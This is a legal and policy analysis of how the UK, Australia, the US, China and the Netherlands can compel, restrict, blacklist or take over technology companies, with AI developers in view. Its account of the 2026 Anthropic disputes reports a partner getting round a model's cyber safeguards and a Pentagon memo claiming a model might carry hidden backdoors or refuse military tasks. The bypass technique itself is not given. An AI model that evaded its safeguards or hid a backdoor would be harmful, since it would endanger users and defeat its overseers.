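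In January 2025 the Home Office used the power against Apple. The order was widely understood to target Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that encrypts iCloud backups, photos and other files so that even Apple cannot read them. According to Reason's *Apple Takes U.K. to Court Over Demand To Weaken Encryption* (2025), the order covered content uploaded by any Apple user worldwide. A later tribunal document, reported by Computer Weekly and based on assumed facts, describes a wider order covering all iCloud data, with or without the feature. Apple refused to build a backdoor and stopped offering the feature to new users in Britain.

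The Home Office withdrew the worldwide demand after objections from Washington. Computer Weekly's *Home Office issues new 'backdoor' order over Apple encryption* describes a second order, reportedly from September 2025, that covers only British users. In July 2026, Apple complained about the second order to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the court that handles disputes over surveillance, according to IBTimes UK's *Apple Fights Secret UK Government Backdoor Order*.

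The Home Secretary argued that even confirming the existence of the notice to Apple would damage national security. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal rejected that argument on November 19, 2026, in *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026). Keenan and Basri (2026), in *The Ticker Tape*, say this is the first time a British court or tribunal has publicly confirmed a specific surveillance order against the government's wishes. The ruling left the notice in force, and TechRadar expects a final hearing in 2027 (*'A victory for privacy:' UK forced to confirm Apple's encryption backdoor order*).

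An AI developer could receive a similar notice if it designed a chatbot whose conversations it could not read. The act applies to telecommunications operators, including providers of services that help people create, manage or store communications, which probably covers providers of hosted models. But a notice under section 253 is meant to ensure that operators can comply with warrants, so it would be a poor basis for demanding weights so that an agency could run the model for its own purposes.

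Section 252 of the same act would suit that purpose better, but it is much less famous, and a coder who learned about British law from the Apple case would probably miss it. It lets a Secretary of State give a telecommunications operator in the UK a national security notice, which can require the operator to provide services or facilities that help an intelligence service work "more securely or more effectively". Priority access to a model easily fits that wording, and lending engineers arguably does too. The approval, secrecy and review rules are the same as for technical capability notices, and officials cannot use section 252 mainly to avoid needing a warrant.

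### Australia's ban on systemic weaknesses

Australia's Assistance and Access Act 2018 creates three instruments for getting help from companies. A technical assistance request is voluntary. A technical assistance notice compels a company to give help it can already give, and a technical capability notice compels it to build something new. The act covers almost anyone who provides an electronic service to a user in Australia, so it covers developers who host models for users there, wherever the developers are based.

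The permitted kinds of help include removing encryption, handing over technical information, modifying a service and concealing that any of this happened. The help must be for purposes such as investigating serious crime or safeguarding national security. A notice must be reasonable, proportionate, practicable and technically feasible, and it cannot replace a warrant where the law requires one. A company that disobeys faces a civil penalty, which was about A$10 million when the act passed.

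The best-known limit bars any notice that would require a company to build a "systemic weakness" into its encryption or other electronic protection, or stop it from repairing one. The act defines a systemic weakness as one that affects a whole class of technology. A weakness introduced selectively into technology connected with a particular person does not count, unless it would endanger the security of other people's information. An order like the first British notice to Apple would probably breach the ban.

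The ban would protect an AI developer less, because it covers authentication and encryption but not a model's refusal to help build a weapon. An agency that wanted a developer to secretly change a chatbot's behavior for one suspect could cite the provisions on modifying and concealing a service. Officials would still have to show that the change was proportionate and served an investigation, so a demand to remove the safeguards from the whole model would be hard to justify.

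Australian judges do not approve these notices before companies receive them. In 2020, James Renwick, then the country's independent monitor of national security legislation, recommended that an independent body approve them first.

### American surveillance orders and the All Writs Act

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978 lets a special court order a company to provide the "information, facilities, or technical assistance" needed to watch a specific target. Section 702, added in 2008 and repeatedly renewed by Congress, works on a larger scale. The court approves general procedures for a year at a time, and the attorney general and the director of national intelligence then direct providers to help collect the communications of foreigners abroad.

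In 2024 Congress extended section 702 to service providers with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, after the court had ruled that one company, reportedly a data center operator, fell outside the older definition. The new wording probably covers many AI data centers, but it only lets the government compel help with surveillance. American providers must also hand over data they control, even if they store it abroad. Congress established this in the 2018 CLOUD Act, in response to an appeal that Microsoft won over emails held in Dublin.

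Companies can challenge FISA orders, but they do so in secret. Yahoo challenged demands under a predecessor of section 702 and lost on appeal in 2008, after the government had threatened it with fines of $250,000 a day. The public did not learn that Yahoo was the company involved until 2013.

The closest American precedent for a demand for model weights may be the case of Lavabit, a small encrypted email service. In 2013 the FBI, seeking to monitor one customer, obtained orders for the private keys that protected every customer's traffic. The owner handed them over late and then shut the service down. An appeals court upheld the contempt finding against him in 2014 on procedural grounds, so it did not decide whether surveillance law entitled the government to the keys.

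Investigators have turned to the All Writs Act of 1789 when no surveillance statute covers the help they want. In 1977 the Supreme Court used it to make a telephone company help the FBI record the numbers a suspect dialed. The court considered how closely the company was connected to the matter, how heavy the burden on the company was and whether the FBI needed its help.

The FBI relied on that decision against Apple. In February 2016, a magistrate judge in California ordered the company to write software that would let investigators guess the passcode of an iPhone used by one of the attackers who killed 14 people in San Bernardino. Apple estimated that the work would take six to ten employees two to four weeks, and argued that the tool would endanger every iPhone owner. Thirteen days after the California order, Magistrate Judge James Orenstein in New York refused to compel Apple's help in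 a Brooklyn drug case. He reasoned that Congress had considered giving the government this kind of power but had not done so, and that a court should not grant it under a general statute. The government got into both phones by other means and dropped the cases against Apple, so no appeals court ruled on the question.

A court would probably find retraining a frontier model more burdensome than the few weeks of work demanded of Apple. The All Writs Act also requires an underlying case, such as a search warrant that the help would carry out, so an intelligence agency could not use the act just to get a better model.

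### The procedures side by side

| Power | Who issues it | Who approves it | Disclosure | Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China: article 14 request | State security, police or military intelligence | The article names nobody | Recipients must keep intelligence work secret | Complaint to the authorities; the law provides no specific appeal |
| UK: technical capability or national security notice | Secretary of State | Judicial commissioner | Only with the Secretary of State's permission | Review by the Secretary of State; complaint to the tribunal |
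| Australia: technical assistance notice | Head of the domestic intelligence agency or a police force | Federal police commissioner, for state forces only | Unauthorized disclosure is a crime; companies may publish totals | Court review of legality |
| Australia: technical capability notice | Attorney-General | Communications minister | Same as above | Assessment by a technical expert and a former judge; court review of legality |
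| US: individual FISA order | Surveillance court | Attorney general approves the application | Secret; companies may publish approximate totals | Surveillance court, its court of review, then the Supreme Court |
| US: section 702 directive | Attorney general and director of national intelligence | Surveillance court approves yearly procedures, not each directive | Same as above | Same as above |
| US: All Writs Act order | Federal court | The judge who issues it | Public unless the judge seals it | Ordinary appeal |

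Secrecy is another reason to code statutes instead of counting orders. Newspapers described the first notice to Apple within weeks, but 21 months passed before a tribunal confirmed that the company had received a notice.

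## Powers to withdraw a model or blacklist its developer

No government is publicly known to have ordered a frontier developer to hand over a model, but in 2026 the US government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models, and procurement law to bar it from defense contracts. Congress wrote the export law to keep technology away from foreign militaries, and the procurement law to keep saboteurs out of government systems. Both disputes depended on whether the wording of these laws covers an American AI company.

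### The letter of June 12

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. The two share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. It limited Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work.

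Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter. Its main order required the company to obtain a license before giving either model to any "foreign person" anywhere in the world (News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). That included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

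Lutnick's letter did not explain why the restriction was necessary. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the administration's side as described by David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. By Sacks's account, a trusted partner of both the company and the government, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or pull the model, Anthropic refused, and the department turned to export controls as a last resort. Sacks said the bypass could help make a cyber weapon work.

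Anthropic disputed how serious the bypass was. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it said the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, and that recalling models on such grounds would halt every developer's new releases. When it later tested the technique on other models, several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same software flaws, and every model it tested could reproduce the one working exploit. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, through a transparent and fair process set out in statute.

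Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the government based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). But according to Anthropic, the department's AI testing center judged the original safeguards extraordinarily strong.

### The legal grounds

Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company now needs a license for something it could previously export without one. The Export Administration Regulations, which govern what American companies may send abroad, allow these letters. Commerce has regularly used them to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). Commerce does not have to publish a draft or invite comments before sending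 one. Kessler testified that it also does not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, although those departments review ordinary license applications.

The order covered foreigners inside the United States through the "deemed export" rule. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person there, the regulations treat the release as an export to that person's home country. American citizens and lawful permanent residents are not foreign persons.

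Lutnick cited two legal grounds, and neither fits the order well. One is a clause of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The act also requires an interagency process and public notice before Commerce identifies such a technology. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter from the Office of Rep. Liccardo, four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed those steps.

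The other ground is a regulation that lets Commerce require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The order applied worldwide, so even civilians in countries such as Canada needed a license. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that Lutnick did not explain which military intelligence uses the models would serve.

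### Whether using a hosted model is an export

The regulations fit model weights best, because sending the file abroad or giving a foreign engineer in California access to it could plausibly count as an export. But Anthropic's ordinary users have hosted access to the models without receiving the weights. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* describes what crosses the border as "access to capability rather than possession of technology".

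Commerce's record supports those who doubt that it can control remote access. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) lists three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which Commerce concluded that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Commerce also said in a 2016 rule that potential access to a technology is not by itself a release. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access and would be unnecessary if Commerce already had that power.

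Commerce could reply that a hosted model can leak through distillation, in which a developer sends another company's model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese labs of doing this. But the regulations do not treat giving a finished, runnable program to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export, even though programmers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Harvard Law Review sees no reason to treat distillation more strictly.

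Rozenshtein considers a narrower theory, in which the controlled item is the model's answer rather than the model itself. The regulations define "technology" to include information needed to develop or use other controlled items, and instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. A user does receive the answer, so this theory avoids the problem of release. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves and did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help someone build. To justify banning every answer, including recipes and legal summaries, the government would have to argue that Anthropic's filters could not catch the dangerous ones.

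The Commerce Department probably stretched an existing power. The analysts who concluded in 2025 that no agency could restrict hosted access to a frontier model were not obviously wrong. A coder should record that the United States can restrict foreigners' access to unpublished weights, but that its power to restrict their use of a hosted model is unsettled. Export law gives Commerce no power over Americans' use of a model at home. Americans lost access to Fable 5 only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners. A developer that verified nationality could obey the same letter without losing its domestic customers.

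### How the controls ended

On June 26 Lutnick exempted a list of approved organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the license requirement for Mythos 5. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, he reserved the right to change the list at any time. On June 30 he lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

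As a concession, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that the company also agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick warned that he could reimpose the controls if the company broke those commitments.

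Neither of Lutnick's legal grounds lets Commerce order a developer to retrain a filter, but he got a retrained filter anyway. An indicator that scores each power separately would not capture this, because a government that can switch a model off can bargain for changes it has no power to order. Kessler made the same threat more generally in July, when he told lawmakers that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they stay out of the government's voluntary testing framework.

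No court ruled on any of this. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 in federal court in Washington, asking the judge to cancel the order as beyond the department's authority. Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented the company.

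The Export Control Reform Act would also hinder a later challenger, because it exempts the Commerce Department's decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute people normally use to challenge federal agencies. The challenger would be left mainly with constitutional claims and the argument that the department acted wholly outside its powers. Judges may therefore never settle the export question unless an order lasts long enough for a case to finish.

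### The two supply-chain designations

By June, Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in two courts over the blacklisting that followed its refusal to lift the restrictions on Claude. On February 27, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. About an hour later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with the company. On March 3, he formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes.

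Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, set out the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memorandum. He argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during an operation, that the model might contain hidden biases or backdoors, and that the company's contract terms amounted to a veto over military decisions. He also cited the company's "increasingly hostile" conduct in the press. The memorandum was the government's entire written rationale, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

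Anthropic had told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough to select and kill targets by itself, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI can do with Americans' data. It had also repeatedly offered to help the military move to another supplier. Its evidence about sabotage went unanswered. That evidence showed that Anthropic cannot see, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before using it.

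Section 3252 of the defense procurement code lets the secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems. It defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California held that this definition refers to covert acts, and that a supplier does not become an adversary by asking questions or insisting on contract terms.

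Lin also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had not given it a chance to respond first. She thought the government's conduct undermined its case, because it had just threatened to compel Anthropic to supply the same model, and the day after the designation Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

Section 4713 of the general procurement code, enacted in the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, defines supply chain risk to include the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it. Challenges under that law go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, as Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* (2026) explains. On September 25 the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. According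 to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026), the majority reasoned that "manipulate" does not always imply a bad motive, so the law covers what a supplier does to a product's function regardless of why. The majority therefore found that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was enough to support the designation.

The two results are compatible because the two sections are worded differently. Under section 3252 the Pentagon had to show something like an enemy, while under section 4713 it had to show only that a supplier's choices could deny it a function. The judges also disagreed about matters unrelated to either definition. Lin found that Hegseth had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, whereas the D.C. Circuit attributed the designation to the company's refusal of a contract term. Lin thought the Pentagon's procedural failures were serious, while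 the D.C. Circuit thought they were harmless.

The majority's reading of "manipulate" could apply to almost any AI developer, because developers routinely train their models to refuse some requests. Anthropic petitioned the D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case, complaining that the law now "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government urged the full court on November 18 to deny the petition (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

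In California, Lin permanently barred the government from enforcing the section 3252 designation. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* predicted an appeal, but National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) reported in October that there had been no further action in that case. Anthropic remains excluded for now because, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes, the government needed to win only one case.

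### Command or a buyer's refusal

Any buyer can turn down a seller, so an indicator that counted a refusal to buy as legal power over the seller would credit every government that has a budget. A better test is whether the order binds someone other than the government in dealings that are not the government's own.

Trump's instruction to federal agencies fails this test, because the government was choosing its own tools. Lin still considered it unlawful because of the retaliation and the lack of notice, but she noted that nobody disputes the Pentagon's freedom to choose its AI vendor. Hegseth's announcement passes, because it would have stopped a company that sells boots to the army from using Claude to answer customers' emails. But the government conceded in court that no statute authorized that order, so it should add nothing to a score for legal power.

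Section 4713 is the hard case because it does bind private companies. According to Mondaq (2026), contractors must keep Anthropic's products out of their work for the Pentagon once a contracting officer applies the order to their contract. They may still use Claude for other customers and in their own back offices. The restriction is much like a restaurant forbidding its suppliers to use a certain pesticide on the vegetables it buys.

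Excluding a developer from government contracts is a refusal to buy that extends some way down the supply chain. When the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic, the company could choose to lose the business and sue, whereas a company that willfully defies a priority order under the Defense Production Act commits a crime. The best argument for calling blacklisting command is that the Pentagon has more power than an ordinary customer. Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, and contractors may find it easier to drop Claude altogether than to prove that they keep it out of military work. A smaller developer might have given in. An indicator should still record exclusion from contracts in a separate column and not add it to the power to withdraw a model from the public.

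### China's approval system and export rules

China has much more direct power over public AI services. Under article 17 of its 2023 measures on generative AI, a provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilize people must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration before launch. Officials call this process "filing", but in practice it works as approval because a provider cannot lawfully open the service without it. The agency reported that 302 services had completed the process by the end of 2024.

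Approval also affects how the model behaves. A 2024 technical standard for these assessments requires the model to refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. Chinese officials can make changes to a model a condition of entering the market, whereas American officials had to threaten Anthropic's access to its whole market to get one filter changed.

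Article 21 lets the authorities order a provider to suspend a launched service if the provider refuses to correct a violation or the violation is serious. The measures do not cover companies that develop or use a model without offering it to the public in mainland China, so a lab could still use an unapproved model internally.

The best domestic precedent for a sudden cut-off is the case of the ride-hailing company Didi. In July 2021, days after Didi listed its shares in New York, the Cyberspace Administration opened a cybersecurity review, stopped the company from registering new users and ordered app stores to remove its app. The regulator fined Didi about 8 billion yuan a year later and did not let it register new users again until January 2023. Existing users kept the service, so the order was narrower than the one Anthropic received.

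China's Export Control Law of 2020 resembles the American rules, but its wording applies more easily to hosted models. Article 12 requires a license to export unlisted goods, technologies and services once officials notify the exporter that these items may endanger national security. Because the article includes services, Chinese officials would not have to argue that answering a question transfers technology. The law also treats supplying a controlled item to a foreigner as an export.

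On October 16, 2026, the commerce ministry proposed specific controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026), the draft would cover overseas deployment of restricted models but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It would therefore not restrict the kind of use that Lutnick's letter shut down, although Beijing could still apply article 12 in individual cases.

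The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers. It would therefore matter most for unreleased models, including any a lab wanted to publish, though exports for open-source release would get simplified licensing. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026) adds that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect. A coder should record the registration duty now and wait for the final text before scoring the rest.

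### The nearest British and Australian powers

British officials can also inform an exporter that an unlisted item needs a license. They may do so if the item could contribute to weapons of mass destruction, or to military uses in certain countries, including China. The rules cover software and technology sent electronically, so they could stop a transfer of weights, but it is similarly unclear whether they cover hosted access. Britain has no general deemed-export rule, so a foreign engineer in London could normally keep working on a model that the developer could not send abroad.

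The Procurement Act 2023 lets ministers put a supplier on a debarment list if they decide the supplier threatens national security. The test does not mention an adversary or a malicious motive, so it is closer to section 4713 than to section 3252. The supplier can appeal to a court.

The Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 lets a minister designate a vendor and direct private telecoms companies to limit their use of its products, which goes further than the government refusing to buy them itself. In 2022 the government used this power to make 35 operators remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. The same power could force telecoms companies to drop an AI developer, but it doesn't cover the developer's other customers.

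Amendments in 2024 added a deemed-export rule to Australia's Defence Trade Controls Act 2012. The rule requires a permit to supply listed technology to many foreigners inside the country, with exceptions that include British and American citizens. It would cover an AI model only if the model matched an entry on the government's defense and strategic goods list.

The Weapons of Mass Destruction (Prevention of Proliferation) Act 1995 suits hosted models better because it lets the defense minister prohibit someone from providing services, as well as goods, that may assist a weapons program. The minister could use it to stop a developer from serving a particular customer, but not to withdraw a model from the public for being good at hacking.

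In February 2025, Australia's Department of Home Affairs ordered federal agencies to remove the Chinese developer DeepSeek's products from government devices. The government was acting only as a customer, and private companies and citizens remained free to use the products.

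## Powers to take over a company or a data center

The powers described so far leave a company's own managers in charge, even when they must obey an order. Takeover powers let the state act without them. Newspapers often call all of these "seizure", but a codebook needs narrower terms. From the least control to the most, they are:

1. requisition, in which the state takes particular property, such as a building or a set of chips, or uses it for a time, normally for payment;
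2. trusteeship, in which an independent trustee votes the owners' shares, so the owners keep their property but cannot choose the managers;
3. forced management, in which the state overrules or replaces the managers;
4. seizure, in which the state takes possession of the whole business and operates it, although the owners keep legal title;
5. nationalization, in which the state becomes the owner, usually for good.

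If a trustee answers to a court, the owners lose control but ministers do not gain it. Some laws give officials a weaker power than any of these, letting them direct one operation at a private site, for example by deciding when it must run its generators.

### Youngstown and what remains of American seizure law

On April 4, 1952, during the Korean War, the steelworkers' union gave notice of a nationwide strike to begin on April 9. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), President Truman believed a stoppage would endanger national defense because almost every weapon contains steel. Hours before the strike, he ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take possession of most of the country's steel mills and run them. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to stay on as managers for the government, so little changed inside the mills.

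The companies sued, and on June 2 the Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the power to seize the mills had to come from an act of Congress or the Constitution. Two statutes let the president take private property, but the government admitted it had not met their conditions. In 1947, Congress had also rejected a general power to seize plants during labor disputes.

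The ruling is less absolute than its reputation suggests. Only Black and Justice William O. Douglas insisted that a president always needs specific authority to seize private property, according to the encyclopedia entry *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Robert Jackson argued that a president's power is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress and uncertain when Congress is silent. A president who seized an AI developer without a statute would probably argue that Congress has never considered the question.

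The president might not need that argument, because one of the two statutes Black mentioned, section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948, is still in force. Congress let the other, the requisition title of the Defense Production Act, lapse in 1953. Section 18 lets the president order articles or materials for the armed forces from any facility able to produce them. If the company refuses to fill the order, he can take possession of the facility and have a government agency operate it, with compensation for the owner. He needs no declaration of war, but Congress must have authorized the purchase for the exclusive use of the armed forces. A similar provision in the military code applies when the country is at war or war is imminent.

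Congress wrote section 18 for factories. A weights file might count as an article, and a data center as a facility that produces it, but hosted access to a model is a service, and the section does not mention services. The president can therefore seize some companies that refuse a military order, but it is unclear whether AI developers are among them. A coder who read only Youngstown would wrongly record that he cannot seize any company.

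### Section 706 of the Communications Act

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 is better known among people who worry about an internet shutdown. According to JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025), its main powers let the president make phone companies give defense communications priority, suspend the communications regulator's rules, close stations, and take control of wire or radio facilities. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, at the University of Pennsylvania, traces the section to a 1912 law on radio licenses and calls Section 706's powers "little used and largely forgotten" and their terms ambiguous.

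The section has different triggers for radio and for wire, though JURIST gives the trigger simply as wartime or a national emergency. For radio, a proclaimed disaster or "other national emergency" is enough, in the wording that Reason quotes. Congress later added wire facilities, and according to U.S. Congress' *Powers of President*, the committee report on that change, the power over them applies only in war or threatened war. Data centers connect to their customers mainly by fiber-optic cable, which counts as wire, so an ordinary national emergency would not be enough to trigger the power over those connections.

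Even in wartime, the section applies only partly to a data center. The act's definition of wire communication includes equipment and services incidental to transmission. That covers the network links that carry a chatbot's answers, and perhaps the servers that produce them, but hardly a cluster that only trains models. A president could cut off a hosted model by closing the links, but taking them over would not give him the model.

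### Requisition in China and Britain

China's National Defense Mobilization Law, in force since July 2010, contains the broadest requisition power among the four countries. The authorities can use it only after the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the national legislature, decides on a full or partial mobilization in response to a threat to the state's sovereignty, unity, territory or security. If official reserves cannot meet the need in time, the authorities may requisition civilian resources, which the law defines as the facilities, equipment, sites and other materials that organizations or individuals use for production, services or daily life.

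A data center clearly fits that definition. It is less clear whether model weights do, because the Chinese word for "materials" ordinarily means physical supplies. The exemptions protect homes, household necessities and the essentials of welfare institutions, so none would help an AI company. If a company refuses, the authorities can fine it and force it to comply. When they have finished using the property, they must return it, restore what they altered, and compensate the owner for damage and direct losses.

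The same law also requires men aged 18 to 60 and women aged 18 to 55, unless exempt, to perform defense service during a mobilization, including support for military operations. Officials could therefore requisition a data center and assign its own engineers to keep it running. Outside a mobilization, China's Civil Code and Emergency Response Law allow temporary requisition for disasters and epidemics, but those powers would be a poor basis for taking over an AI lab.

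In the United Kingdom, emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 may provide for the requisition or confiscation of property "with or without compensation". "Property" is broad enough to include a data center and perhaps the model weights stored there. Taking either without payment would be hard to defend under the Human Rights Act, which protects possessions. The regulations cannot compel military service or ban strikes, so ministers could order a data center's engineers to keep working, but the engineers could still strike.

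Britain's National Security and Investment Act 2021 also lets a minister appoint someone to run or supervise a business's activities, even when there is no emergency. The power applies only where a purchase of the company, its shares or its assets creates a national security risk, so a minister could not use it against a developer whose ownership had not changed.

### Australia's power to step into a data center

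Of these laws, only Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 names data storage and processing as a sector. Parliament added the sector in 2021, along with powers to intervene during serious cyber incidents. A data center counts as critical infrastructure mainly if it serves governments or handles business-critical data for other critical infrastructure. A cluster that a developer uses only to train its own models would probably not qualify.

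Australia's home affairs minister can authorize officials to demand information, to direct a company to do or stop doing something, or to ask the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic spying and cyber defense agency, to intervene. The minister can do this only if an incident poses a material risk of serious harm to Australia's stability, defense or national security, and no other regulatory system offers a practical and effective response. The government can give a direction or intervene only if the company is also unwilling or unable to deal with the incident properly itself.

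An intervention also needs the agreement of the prime minister and the defense minister. The agency's staff can then enter the premises, alter how computers work, install programs, copy or delete data, and remove machines. An authorization lasts up to 20 days. A 2024 amendment also allowed directions in other kinds of emergency, including physical ones, but the agency can still intervene only after a cyber incident.

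This power is narrower than China's but allows more direct intervention in computer systems. If thieves were copying a model's weights from an Australian cloud provider, the agency could change the provider's systems to lock them out. It could copy the weights itself only if responding to the theft required it. The law does not authorize the government to take over a data center just to use its computing power.

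### Nexperia and the Dutch law of 1952

Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by the Chinese electronics group Wingtech, makes simple chips for cars and consumer electronics. On September 30, 2025, the Dutch economics minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act against it. No minister had used the 1952 act before. The Dutch government (2025) accused Nexperia's chief executive of improperly moving product assets, money, technology and knowledge to a foreign entity.

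The act lets any minister give orders to whoever holds certain goods. The original text in the Dutch official gazette (Staatsblad, 1952) defines "goods" as all things, movable or immovable, tangible or intangible. Model weights would fit that definition more easily than the wording of any takeover law in the four main countries. The power originally applied in war, danger of war or related exceptional circumstances.

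The current trigger is easier to meet. A minister need only judge an order necessary to keep goods available "in preparation for emergencies", according to a translation of the wording in questions from the lower house of parliament, the Tweede Kamer (2025). The questioner asked which emergency the minister had relied on. Answering a similar question, the ministry described no emergency under way, only transfers that it considered a direct risk to Europe's production capacity and chip supply.

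The order took effect the same day. The minister kept it quiet because it was commercially sensitive, according to his letter to parliament (Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs, *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken*, 2025), and it became public through third parties on October 12. By then Britain, Germany, the United States and China had known for almost two weeks, according to a timeline from the ministry.

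For a year, Nexperia could not change its assets, intellectual property, activities or staff, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). Karremans could also block or reverse decisions that might harm the company or Europe's supply of chips, according to the Dutch government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025). Ordinary production continued under the company's own managers. The arrangement was a mild version of forced management, because the minister could stop or reverse a decision but had no general power to make one.

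Wingtech lost control of Nexperia through a separate court case. The day after the minister's order, several Nexperia directors applied to the Enterprise Chamber, the part of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that handles disputes inside companies. The chamber suspended the chief executive, appointed a temporary director with the deciding vote, and transferred all but one of the shares to an administrator. According to the court's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*, the transfer is temporary and the minister's order played no part in the court's reasoning.

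Press reports that the Dutch government "seized control" of Nexperia conflate the two procedures. A coder should count the minister's veto as a Dutch government power but not the court's measures. The court ordered those under ordinary company law at the directors' request, and the minister could not instruct the administrator.

China responded with export controls on Nexperia's Chinese operations, which threatened supplies to carmakers. Karremans suspended his order on November 19, 2025, after talks with Beijing. Nexperia must still inform the minister of any transfers of production resources and knowledge between its sites, according to the law firm Loyens & Loeff.

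The trusteeship outlasted the order. In February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered an investigation and kept its measures in place. By November, the court-appointed officials were preparing to ask investors about buying a majority or minority stake in Nexperia, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). Wingtech calls their conduct expropriation in a filing quoted by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times in *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit*. Wingtech's subsidiary still legally owns the shares, but it has not recovered its votes more than a year after the order.

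### A steel law in a day

British Steel ran the last two blast furnaces in the United Kingdom, at Scunthorpe in northern England. In the spring of 2025 its Chinese owner, Jingye, stopped buying enough raw materials to keep them going. A blast furnace that goes cold is extremely expensive to restart, and ministers had no obvious way under existing law to make Jingye keep the furnaces lit. The government called Parliament back from its Easter break on Saturday, April 12, and both houses passed the Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act that day.

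The act lets the business secretary order a steel company in England or Wales to keep using specified equipment if the company may stop using it and the public interest requires its continued use. If the company disobeys, or he expects it to, he can do anything with the equipment that the company could have done. His officials can enter the site by force, buy supplies and give instructions to staff. Disobedience is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison.

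Within days, officials had secured coking coal and iron ore, and British Steel had a new interim chief executive. This was a complete case of forced management, since the state made the operating decisions while Jingye kept the shares. Parliament set no expiry date, so the arrangement could end only if ministers withdrew or reached a deal with the owner, or if Parliament passed another law.

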